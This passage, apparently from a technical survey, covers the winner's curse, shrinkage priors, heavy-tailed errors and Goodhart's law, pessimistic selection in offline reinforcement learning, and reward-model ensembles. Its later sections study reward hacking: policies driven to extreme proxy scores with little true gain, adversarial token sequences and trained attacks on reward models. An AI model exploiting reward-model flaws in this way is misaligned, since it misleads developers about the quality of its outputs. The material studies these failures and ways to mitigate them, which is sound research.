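Whether a correction helps also depends on which quantity the decision maker wants to know. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish two quantities that people call the winner's curse. The selective winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus its true value, the overestimation discussed so far. The global winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option. If the winner has an estimate of 10 and a true value of 6, and the best option has a true value of 7, the selective curse is 4 and the global curse is 3.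 The difference of 1 is the regret, the loss from choosing the wrong option.

Berman and colleagues compared corrections using only simulations. The simplest design split 20 to 100 participants between two treatments, and the true difference ranged from zero to one standard deviation of individual outcomes. When the treatments were equally effective, cross-fitting had the least bias. Cross-fitting splits the data in half, picks a winner in each half, estimates its value from the other half and averages the two results. When the difference was 0.8 standard deviations or more, the raw estimate did best on nearly every measure, because there was little bias to remove and each correction added noise.

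The raw estimates were also best for minimising regret, since choosing on half the data leads to more mistakes. With 100 participants and a difference of half a standard deviation, choosing on the full data gives the worse treatment 0.6% of the time, compared with 3.9% for half the data. Andrews and colleagues found a similar loss in their JOBSTART simulations, where selecting on half the data lowered the average effect of the chosen site by more than a quarter.

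A second set of simulations copied conditions on Optimizely, a platform for testing websites, with 5,700 visitors, two to ten versions of a page and no true effect for 82% of versions. Empirical Bayes had the lowest mean squared error when there were few versions, but resampling corrections did better than it as the number grew. Berman and colleagues estimated the prior from the versions within a single experiment, whereas a company that has run many experiments could estimate it from those. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about how well shrinkage works with a prior of that kind.

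### What a wrong prior costs

Suppose ten options have true values with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is 4. The highest estimate averages 3.4, and the true value behind it averages 0.7. Different priors lead to these forecasts for the winner:

| Prior used | Shrinkage factor | Average forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (mean 0, variance 1) | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Too narrow (mean 0, variance 0.25) | 0.06 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
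| Too wide (mean 0, variance 16) | 0.80 | 2.8 | +2.1 |
| From better options (mean 2, variance 1) | 0.20 | 2.3 | +1.6 |
| None (raw estimate) | 1.00 | 3.4 | +2.8 |

A prior that is too narrow makes the forecast too low, so a company might reject a change that was worth its cost. One that is too wide leaves most of the original overestimate in place. If the estimates for all options are equally noisy, neither mistake changes which option ranks first.

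A prior from the wrong kind of options produces an error of (1 − s) times the difference in means. The error is largest for the noisiest estimates, which depend most on the prior. More past cases of the wrong kind don't reduce it, and may make people more confident in the mistaken forecast. If the options come from two groups with different averages, using a single prior can also change the ranking, as it would for the previous section's drug from a class with a good record.

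### Which past cases count

Efron discusses the choice of past cases under the name "relevance". *A default prior for regression coefficients* uses a very broad group. Without more specific information, it treats papers in the medical database MEDLINE as interchangeable and estimates a prior for a new study from a sample of their results. Someone who knows more about the new study should use a narrower group. When the options differ in known ways, the prior can depend on those differences. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) extends Tweedie's formula to this case by replacing the density of all estimates with the density among options that share the same characteristics. A narrower group resembles the present case more closely but supplies fewer estimates from which to learn the prior.

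The past cases must also include the failures. A company that keeps records only of the changes it launched will estimate a prior mean that is too high, and shrinking towards that mean will leave new winners overestimated.

Estimating the prior from past options requires exchangeability. Before seeing the estimates, there must be no reason to expect the present option's true value to be higher, lower or more variable than those of the past options, once the prior accounts for known differences.

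## When very large errors are common

The shrinkage formula multiplies every estimate's distance from the prior mean by the same factor, so a higher estimate always gives a higher posterior mean. This formula is right when the noise is normal and equally large for every option. It can be badly wrong when most errors are small and a few are enormous, because a very high estimate is then more likely to come from a large error than from a very good option.

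### One faulty measurement in a hundred

Suppose a laboratory screens options whose true values follow a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. In 99% of measurements, the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. In the other 1%, the instrument malfunctions and the standard deviation is 10, but the laboratory can't tell which measurements are affected.

If the laboratory could tell, it would multiply each sound score by 1/2 and each faulty one by 1/101. Since it can't, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the two results:

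E[μ | V] = (1 − q)V/2 + qV/101,

where q is the probability that a measurement with score V is faulty. Sound scores have variance 1 + 1 = 2 and faulty ones 1 + 100 = 101, so Bayes' rule gives the odds

q/(1 − q) = (1/99) × √(2/101) × exp(V²/4 − V²/202).

The first two factors are small because malfunctions are rare and their scores are spread over a wide range. But the exponential grows so fast that it soon outweighs them. The last column of the table shows the result of a normal model that has the same total noise variance, 1.99, and multiplies every score by 0.33.

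| Score | Chance of a malfunction | Posterior mean | Normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 7% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 39% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 0.1 | 2.7 |

The posterior mean peaks at a score of about 4.3 and then falls sharply, because a very high score is much more consistent with a faulty measurement than a sound one. A score of 6, for example, lies 4.2 standard deviations from the mean if the measurement is sound but only 0.6 if it is faulty. The normal model shrinks ordinary scores too much and extreme scores far too little, and it never changes the ranking.

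The mistake matters more as the number of options grows. With a thousand options, the highest score exceeds 6 about 94% of the time. These are the average true values of the chosen option under two rules:

| Number of options | Choosing the highest score | Choosing the highest posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

Going from a hundred options to a thousand makes the first rule much worse and the second slightly better.

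### Light and heavy tails

The tail function F̄(x) of a distribution is the probability of a value above x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if e^(tx)F̄(x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0, and light-tailed otherwise. A heavy tail therefore shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while log-normal distributions and power laws have heavy ones. A value above 20 is about 22,000 times rarer than a value above 10 if F̄(x) = e^(−x), but only eight times rarer if F̄(x) = x^(−3).

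The laboratory's noise is technically light-tailed, since its largest errors come from a normal distribution. The posterior mean therefore starts to rise again at very high scores, but it doesn't return to 1.9 until the score reaches about 190. Kwa and colleagues face a similar technicality with language models, whose scores must have a maximum because the models accept only finitely many inputs. They call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

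The *AISC team report*, from a 2023 AI Safety Camp project, works through a version with a truly heavy tail. Each option's noise is normal, with a standard deviation drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.3. The expected true value peaks at a modest score, then decays to the prior mean as scores increase. In another example in the report, where the errors cluster around three different values, the expected true value rises and falls several times within the ordinary range of scores.

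*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition that rules out such a fall. If the noise is independent of the true value and the logarithm of its density is concave, the posterior mean never falls as the score rises, whatever the prior. For normal noise, the slope of the posterior mean is the posterior variance divided by the noise variance, which can't be negative. The laboratory's noise fails the condition because its log density drops steeply at first but flattens beyond an error of about 4.

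Gui and colleagues also work out where the posterior mean ends up when true values have an upper limit. Suppose half of a language model's answers are correct, and a reward model gives each answer a score of 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong, plus noise.

- If the noise is normal, the probability that an answer is correct approaches 100% as its score rises.
- If the noise has a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to e^(−|x|), any score above 1 is e times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one. The probability levels off at e/(1 + e), or 73%.
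- If the noise follows a power law, an extreme score is almost equally likely either way, and the probability returns to 50%.

### Heavy tails under a divergence penalty

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, the version they started with. The standard penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

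D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) and P(x) are the probabilities that the base model and the trained model give to response x. The hope is that a model close to its base can't go far wrong, even if the reward model is faulty.

Kwa and colleagues proved that this hope fails when scores are heavy-tailed. From any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, one can construct another whose mean is as high, and whose KL divergence from the first is as small, as one likes. The construction raises the probability of scoring above a threshold t from F̄(t) to c/t and leaves the relative probabilities on each side unchanged. This raises the mean by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of responses now score more than t. The divergence is at most about −(c/t) log F̄(t). With a heavy tail, −log F̄(t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

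If F̄(t) = t^(−3) and c = 10, making 1% of responses score above 1,000 raises the average score by about 15, with a divergence of 0.15. Making one response in 100,000 score above a million raises the average by the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003. With the exponential tail e^(−t), the divergence is about 10 for both thresholds.

If the true value is light-tailed, a small divergence from the base model can't raise its average by much. A trained model can then have an enormous average score and be no better than the base model, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". The theorem doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value. It applies to language models because they build a response one token at a time and the score depends only on the finished text.

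However, the theorem shows only that such models exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the score and the divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which could still improve the true value. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, as some developers do. They also prove that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the optimal model's average true value grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed.

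Best-of-N is less exposed to this problem, since it can make a given response at most N times as likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, bound how far it can raise the average score for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. But a bound on the score doesn't guarantee any gain in true value. In a second model of optimisation, Kwa and colleagues keep only options whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail (plus a mild regularity condition), the average true value of the remaining options returns to the prior mean as the threshold rises. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential, and the true value has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

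### Weak and strong forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a proxy that becomes useless from one that becomes harmful. They consider the correlation between proxy and target among the options with the highest proxy values. A correlation near zero is the weak form of Goodhart's law, and a negative one is the strong form. Their main results assume that the error is independent of the target.

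When target and error are both normal, the correlation between score and target falls towards zero extremely slowly as the selection threshold rises. When the target is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation reaches exactly zero beyond some threshold, and the expected target stops improving. If the error instead follows a power law, the expected target first rises and then drops back to what a random choice would give. Options with a low target value need a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the required error, the further they tend to overshoot, so poor options receive a disproportionate share of the very highest scores.

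El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough rule for such cases, selecting no smaller a fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target before selection. A correlation of 0.9 would justify discarding only about half of the options, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too cautious when the target also has a heavy tail. If the errors and the target both follow power laws and the target's tail is heavier, an extreme score probably reflects an extreme true value. The correlation among the top options then approaches 1, and heavy shrinkage would be a mistake.

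#### Errors that depend on the true value

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and study two cases. In the first, target and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. If a > b, the expected target among options scoring above m is approximately

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

for large m. This keeps growing with m, although the correlation between proxy and target still vanishes. They call the outcome benign. With c = 0, the factor multiplying m is the ordinary shrinkage factor a/(a + b).

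Their second case is a single example, with an exponential target and a power-law error that tends to be largest when the target is small. As the threshold rises, the target falls to its minimum of zero, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This reverses the usual pattern, so results for independent errors are an unreliable guide to dependent ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a dependent case where the expected target falls to minus infinity, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the target.

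Dependence can also cause trouble when every error is normal. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider a reward model that gives correct answers a higher average score but scores wrong answers less consistently. Best-of-N improves at first, because of the difference in averages, and later gets worse, because the most extreme scores come from the group with the larger spread. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

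N = exp((difference in means)²/(2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, this happens at about 260 responses. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, it happens at about seven.

### Measurements of reward models

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal for the Pythia model and for Starling on the Llama text. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

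Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also used a search algorithm to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best ones were so improbable under the Llama model that using them 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03, whereas the theorem describes gains that require little divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and all these tests measured the scores rather than the errors. Kwa and colleagues regard a light-tailed score as good evidence of a light-tailed error, since a heavy-tailed error could produce such a score only if another heavy-tailed component cancelled it.

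If reward-model errors are light-tailed, heavy tails don't explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Kwa and colleagues think it probably fell because error and true value are statistically dependent.

In newer work, Zhang and colleagues also report that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. But when they trained a language model to attack a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with arbitrary token sequences under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than that of a normal distribution. As training continued, the score from Skywork-Reward-V2 kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. So the tail measured on the base model's responses may differ from the tail on responses produced later in training.

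The tail can also differ between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated it separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and found wide variation. But they use "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to a fixed maximum, so their estimates are weak evidence about the rare, enormous errors discussed here.

A more direct test is to check whether the highest-scoring responses are correct. Gui and colleagues did this with 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving writing code, responses in the top eighth by score were correct less often than average. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, accuracy fell from the start, and the loss reached 16.5 points. These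 failures need not come from heavy-tailed errors, since dependence can produce the same pattern.

Gui and colleagues also found that, without information about correctness, the spread of the top scores predicted worse than chance where limiting N would help. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so raising positive scores to the eighth power gives them a much heavier tail but doesn't change which response it selects.

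### Learning the tail from limited data

The failure in the laboratory example is still regressional, because a score is the true value plus independent noise at every level, including the extremes. The zero-disappointment theorem therefore applies if the error model includes the malfunctions. A laboratory that knows about them picks an option with a score near 4.3 over one with a score of 6, and its forecast is right on average.

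The same correction could help in training. Kwa and colleagues note that developers can prevent catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward, but a cap does harm when the true value is heavy-tailed. For example, capping a stock-trading system's reward would remove its incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. Replacing the score with the posterior mean of the true value given that score would discount extreme scores only as far as the distributions of true value and error justify.

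This requires knowing how often very large errors occur, which is the hardest thing to estimate from limited data. Suppose the laboratory calibrates its instrument on 100 options whose true values it already knows. There is a 37% chance that none of the measurements is faulty. In that case, the laboratory would probably conclude that the noise is normal with a standard deviation of about 1, and would shrink a score of 6 to about 3.0 instead of 0.3.

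Drawing more samples helps only up to a point. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with power-law-like noise from Student's t distribution, best-of-N performance began to fall well before N = 512 when the tails were heaviest. With much lighter tails (30 degrees of freedom), it was still rising at N = 512, although their theorem implies that it must eventually fall back to the prior mean. They also prove that if two reward models differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, their expected results under best-of-N differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of true values. If the top 0.1% of scores were entirely misleading, the effect at N = 32 could be no more than about 3% of that range, which a test could easily miss, but at N = 1,000 it could be as much as 63%.

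## Choosing by a lower confidence bound

A posterior mean depends on a prior and an error distribution, and the laboratory in the previous section could easily have got the second one wrong. A lower confidence bound requires less. It needs only a margin w(i) for each option that is at least as large as the error in the option's estimate. The lower bound is the estimate minus the margin,

L(i) = V(i) − w(i),

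and the rule is to choose the option with the highest L(i). An option with a modest estimate can therefore win if its margin is small.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this rule with one that adds the margin instead of subtracting it. Adding the margin makes sense for someone who will choose many times and see each result, because trying an uncertain option provides information about it. Someone who must decide from data already collected gets no such benefit, and so has a reason to subtract.

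### The guarantee

Suppose every estimate is within its margin of the truth. As before, let b be the truly best option and c the option with the highest estimate. The true value of b is at most V(b) + w(b), the true value of c is at least V(c) − w(c), and V(c) is at least V(b). Someone who chooses c therefore loses at most the two margins together:

μ(b) − μ(c) ≤ w(b) + w(c).

Now let l be the option with the highest lower bound. Then

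μ(b) − μ(l) ≤ μ(b) − L(l) ≤ μ(b) − L(b) ≤ 2w(b).

The first inequality holds because the true value of l is at least its lower bound. The second holds because no option has a higher lower bound than l. The third holds because V(b) is at most w(b) below the true value of b, so L(b) is at most 2w(b) below it. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this proof in a footnote to *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and believe the result was already folklore.

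The bound no longer depends on the chosen option's margin. This matters because the option with the highest estimate often has a large margin, and options with large margins are the most likely to have large errors.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) prove in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* that, when someone chooses the option that maximises a proxy, underestimates do little harm as long as the proxy is about right for one good option, but a single large overestimate can ruin the choice. Subtracting a margin reduces overestimates but makes underestimates more common.

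The loss can be small even when the best option is poorly measured, as long as a nearly as good option is measured well. By the same proof, the loss is at most μ(b) − μ(i) + 2w(i) for any option i. If the best option has a margin of 1.0, the basic guarantee allows a loss of up to 2.0. But if another option is only 0.1 worse and has a margin of 0.05, the loss is at most 0.2.

### Options with few measurements

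Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a case where the highest estimate is a poor guide. The best option always pays 0.5. The others pay 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so they are worth 0.25 on average. Suppose the data contain 1,000 results for the best option and one result for each of ten others. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten paid 1 on its single trial. If so, choosing the option with the highest estimate means choosing one worth 0.25, and more data on the best option would not prevent this.

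For payoffs between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues use the margin

w = √(log(2k/δ)/2n),

where k is the number of options, n is the number of results for the option in question, and δ is the accepted chance that some margin is too small. With eleven options and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.055 for the best option and 1.74 for each of the others. The best option's lower bound is about 0.45. A lucky rival's is 1 − 1.74 = −0.74, so the rule picks correctly.

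Subtracting the same margin from every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged, as uniform shrinkage does. The rule can therefore improve the choice only when some estimates are more reliable than others.

### Margins for all options at once

The proof is valid only if the margins hold for all options at once. A one-sided 95% margin for a single normal estimate is 1.64 standard errors. If that margin is applied separately to a thousand options, about fifty of the lower bounds will be above the true values. The rule selects the option with the highest lower bound, which is likely to be one of those fifty. If the thousand options are equally good and equally noisy, the winner's estimate is on average 3.2 standard errors too high, and its lower bound is still 1.6 standard errors too high.

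The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which allows each of the k bounds a 5%/k chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual chances, so it is at most 5%.

| Number of options | Margin in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 3.29 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.33 |

The proof also requires that the best option's estimate isn't too low. This condition applies to only one option, so with a thousand options it adds 0.005% to the chance of failure.

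The correction remains valid when errors are not independent, though its margins are wider than necessary when the options share much of their error. It does depend on how heavy the tails of the error distribution are. The table assumes normal errors, while Xiao and colleagues use a margin of √(2 log(k/δ)) standard errors, which also covers other distributions whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For a thousand options and δ = 5%, their margin is 4.5 standard errors.

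### A floor or a best guess

A posterior mean is right on average if its model is right, whereas a lower confidence bound is deliberately too low. It estimates the least an option is likely to be worth, and it needs no prior. Choosing by the lower bound gives up some expected value, because it means passing over uncertain options that would have been better on average.

Suppose a health service must choose between two treatments whose estimated benefits have normally distributed errors. With two options, the simultaneous margin is 1.96 standard errors. The last two columns show the posterior means if the true benefits of such treatments have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 or 2.

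| Treatment | Estimated benefit | Standard error | Lower bound | Posterior mean (prior SD 4) | Posterior mean (prior SD 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The lower-bound rule chooses A. If the health service knows from many past treatments that the standard deviation is 4, B is better by about 1.1 points on average. A service that makes hundreds of such decisions and cares about the total benefit should choose B.

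If the standard deviation is 2, A is better by 1.8 points. The order of the posterior means reverses at a standard deviation of about 3.2, so someone without good records can't tell which treatment has the higher posterior mean. The lower bounds don't depend on the standard deviation.

A is also the safer choice for someone who needs to avoid a bad result, even if the standard deviation is known to be 4. There is then a 5% chance that B's benefit is below 0.3 and a 5% chance that A's is below 3.1. But A's lower bound of 3.0 would be a poor forecast of its benefit, because it is about a point too low on average.

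With separate margins of 1.64 standard errors, B would have had the higher lower bound, 3.4 against 3.2 for A. The wider simultaneous margin reverses the order, and adding more treatments to the comparison would widen the margin further, lowering B's bound more than A's. However, adding treatments would not change the posterior means of A and B if the prior were known and the errors were independent.

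*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) argues that people with a prior should not use lower bounds to limit regret, the shortfall from the best option. An uncertain option may turn out to be excellent, and avoiding it then causes large regret. Margins from published theory can also be extreme. With fifty separate options and a 10% error tolerance, the FlatOPO algorithm subtracts 24 posterior standard deviations from each option's posterior mean, so it would choose an option with a certain reward of 0 over one whose posterior mean is 20 standard deviations above 0.

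Petrik and colleagues found no margin at which FlatOPO beat choosing the highest posterior mean in their simulations, which used a known normal prior, the most favourable case for posterior means. They accept that lower bounds suit someone who wants to limit how bad the result can be.

### Learning from fixed datasets

Most of the theory behind this rule comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from existing data, such as medical records or logs of human driving, without trying actions itself. Such data usually cover some actions far better than others.

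In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) split the loss from choosing the highest estimate into two parts. The first is V(c) − μ(c), the overestimation of the chosen option, which they call "spurious correlation" because the choice and the errors come from the same data. The second is μ(b) − V(b), the error in the estimate of the best option, which averages to zero if the estimates are unbiased. Subtracting a valid margin from each estimate keeps the chosen option's score from exceeding its true value. This removes the first part, so the remaining loss depends only on uncertainty about the best option.

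Jin and colleagues extend this to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, subtracting a margin from the estimated value of every action in every situation. The total loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the path the best policy would take. A hospital's records would therefore need to cover the best course of treatment well, but not the bad ones, and nobody would have to know in advance which was best. Jin and colleagues also prove that when rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, no method can do much better in the worst case, relative to those margins.

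Rashidinejad and colleagues express the result in terms of N, the total number of records, and 1/C, the share of those records that concern the best option. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the lower-bound rule loses at most about √(C/N), and no method can improve on this in the worst case when C is 2 or more.

When more than half of the records concern the best option, the cruder method of choosing the option that appears most often in the dataset does better than the lower-bound rule. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and two thirds of 100 records concern the best option, the cruder method's expected loss is below 0.003, and it falls exponentially with more data. No single setting of the margin makes the lower-bound rule optimal both in this case and when the best option is rarer. The rule does not have this weakness in a harder problem, where the best option varies between two or more situations.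 There it is optimal for every C, up to logarithmic factors.

#### Neutral and optimistic rules

These results might suggest that pessimism is the only sound approach. Xiao and colleagues showed that a standard criterion does not support that conclusion. A method is minimax optimal if its greatest expected loss, over all the problems it might face, is as small as possible up to a constant factor. Xiao and colleagues considered rules that choose the highest value of

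V(i) + α/√n(i),

where n(i) is the number of observations of option i. A negative α is pessimistic, zero is neutral, and a positive α is optimistic. For fixed numbers of observations, all of these rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α is no larger in either direction than the simultaneous margin requires.

They tie because the worst case includes problems in which the best option has the fewest observations, and no rule can reliably find it there. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) establishes the worst case for the lower-bound rule with a problem of this kind, in which all the other options have no noise. Rashidinejad and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they consider only problems in which the data cover the best option to a stated degree.

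Pessimism and optimism tie in the worst case but can differ greatly on particular problems. Pessimism does well when at least one good option has many observations, while optimism does well when all the bad options do, because those options are then unlikely to be overestimated by much. In simulations with a hundred options, Xiao and colleagues found that pessimism did best when the data concentrated on the best or tenth-best option, and optimism did best when the good options had hardly been tried. They also proved that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem.

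Still, pessimism needs only one good option with plenty of data, which is an easier condition to meet. Suppose five of ten options, picked at random, have unlimited data, and the other five have one observation each. Xiao and colleagues' upper bound on the loss is then smaller for pessimism than for optimism at least 99.6% of the time. In their simulations, too, pessimism was usually best when there were many options. In real data, the options with the most observations are rarely a random selection. Doctors and drivers mostly do what they believe works, which should favour pessimism further.

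Xiao and colleagues also found a criterion by which pessimism is clearly better. It divides the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value for someone who already knows which option is best. The lower-bound rule is close to optimal by this measure, while the neutral and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily worse. Under this criterion, a rule is penalized little for missing an excellent option that nobody had tested properly. That seems reasonable for a doctor choosing among treatments with a long record, but less so for a company looking for a breakthrough.

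#### With a penalty for leaving the base model

The KL penalty in language-model training changes the comparison again. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight 1/η, the optimal trained model multiplies the base model's probability for each response by e^(η × reward) and rescales the results. No response can become more than e^η times as likely as before, which limits the effect of any one lucky estimate.

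Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that developers can then use the estimated rewards without subtracting a margin. The data needed to come within ε of the optimum grow in proportion to 1/ε, the same rate as for pessimistic methods, and the two approaches performed about equally well in simulations. The proof assumes that one of the candidate models of human preferences is true (realizability).

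However, the bound for the neutral method contains the factor e^η, which is about 22,000 when η = 10. In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) analyse a pessimistic rule for a simpler setting with a limited set of responses and directly observed, noisy rewards. Their bound replaces e^η with the largest factor by which the optimal model raises any response's probability. If the base model produces a response with the highest reward 10% of the time, that factor is at most 10. They also prove that their rule is close to optimal whether the penalty is strong or weak. The advantage of pessimism should therefore be greatest when the penalty is weak, although the neutral method may do better in practice than its bound suggests.

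### When the margin is too small

All the guarantees for pessimism assume that the margin covers the real error. Jin and colleagues call a margin an "uncertainty quantifier" if, with a stated probability, it covers the errors in all the estimates at once. If some lower bounds are too high by up to e, the maximum loss given by the proof rises from 2w(b) to 2w(b) + e. The rule also tends to choose options with such bounds, since too small a margin gives an option an advantage over the others.

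Suppose the laboratory with the faulty instrument from the previous section has never noticed a malfunction and assumes that all its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. To get lower bounds for a thousand options, it subtracts 3.9 from every score. This doesn't change the ranking, so it still picks the option with the highest score, which averages about 15. It concludes that the option is worth at least 11, but its true value averages 0.2. The chance that at least one lower bound is too high is about 97%, not the intended 5%.

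A standard error measures only the scatter from limited data. If the people who compare responses consistently overrate confident answers, collecting a hundred times as many comparisons would make a reward model's standard errors about ten times smaller but leave that bias in its scores. Developers can instead base the margin on disagreement among several reward models, how unfamiliar a response is, or the worst case over a set of whole models. The guarantee then holds only if the margin is at least as large as the difference between the reward model's score and the response's true value.

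## Penalising disagreement among reward models

A lower confidence bound needs a margin, but a reward model normally outputs only a score. One way to get a margin is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and measure how far apart their scores are. This spread, called the ensemble disagreement, should be small when the comparisons are enough to determine how good a response is. When they aren't, small random differences in training should push the scores apart.

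A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Developers replace its last layer with a "head" that outputs a single number, then fine-tune the model on human comparisons. A number called the random seed determines the head's initial weights and the order of the comparisons, so repeating the fine-tuning with a new seed produces another member of the ensemble.

### Three ways to combine the scores

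Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores r₁, …, r_k of k reward models into one:

- the mean, r̄ = (1/k) Σ r_j
- the minimum, min r_j
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, r̄ − λ × (1/k) Σ (r_j − r̄)².

One very high score can still raise the mean of the reward models' scores considerably, so using the mean is not pessimistic. The minimum is pessimistic and has nothing to tune, while the variance penalty requires a choice of λ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three as limits or approximations of a single formula for the worst plausible reward.

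Suppose five reward models score three responses to the same prompt, and only the first response, an honest answer, is useful. It gets about 1 from all five models. The second is nonsense that happens to exploit a flaw in one model, so it gets a 6 from that model and 0 from the other four. The third is long but has no content, and it gets about 2 from every model because all five overrate length.

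| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fluke | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| Long and empty | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The fluke ranks above the honest answer under the mean, but last under the minimum and under the variance penalty for any λ above about 0.035. The long, empty answer still ranks first under every rule.

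Using the minimum or the variance also requires scores with a common zero, which reward models lack. One member could score every response to a prompt three points lower than the others do and still make the same predictions. The minimum would then nearly always be that member's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small penalty on (r⁺ + r⁻)² during training, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, to keep each pair of scores centred near zero. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, people often overlook this step. Using the mean doesn't require this step, because a constant offset changes every response's mean by the same amount.

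### Testing against a gold reward model

Most tests of these rules borrow the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement.

The gold model in the original experiment had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. A language model wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model's scores determined which response in each pair was preferred. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation.

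They measured the amount of optimisation by d = √D, where D is the KL divergence from the initial language model. For best-of-N, D is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The gold score closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

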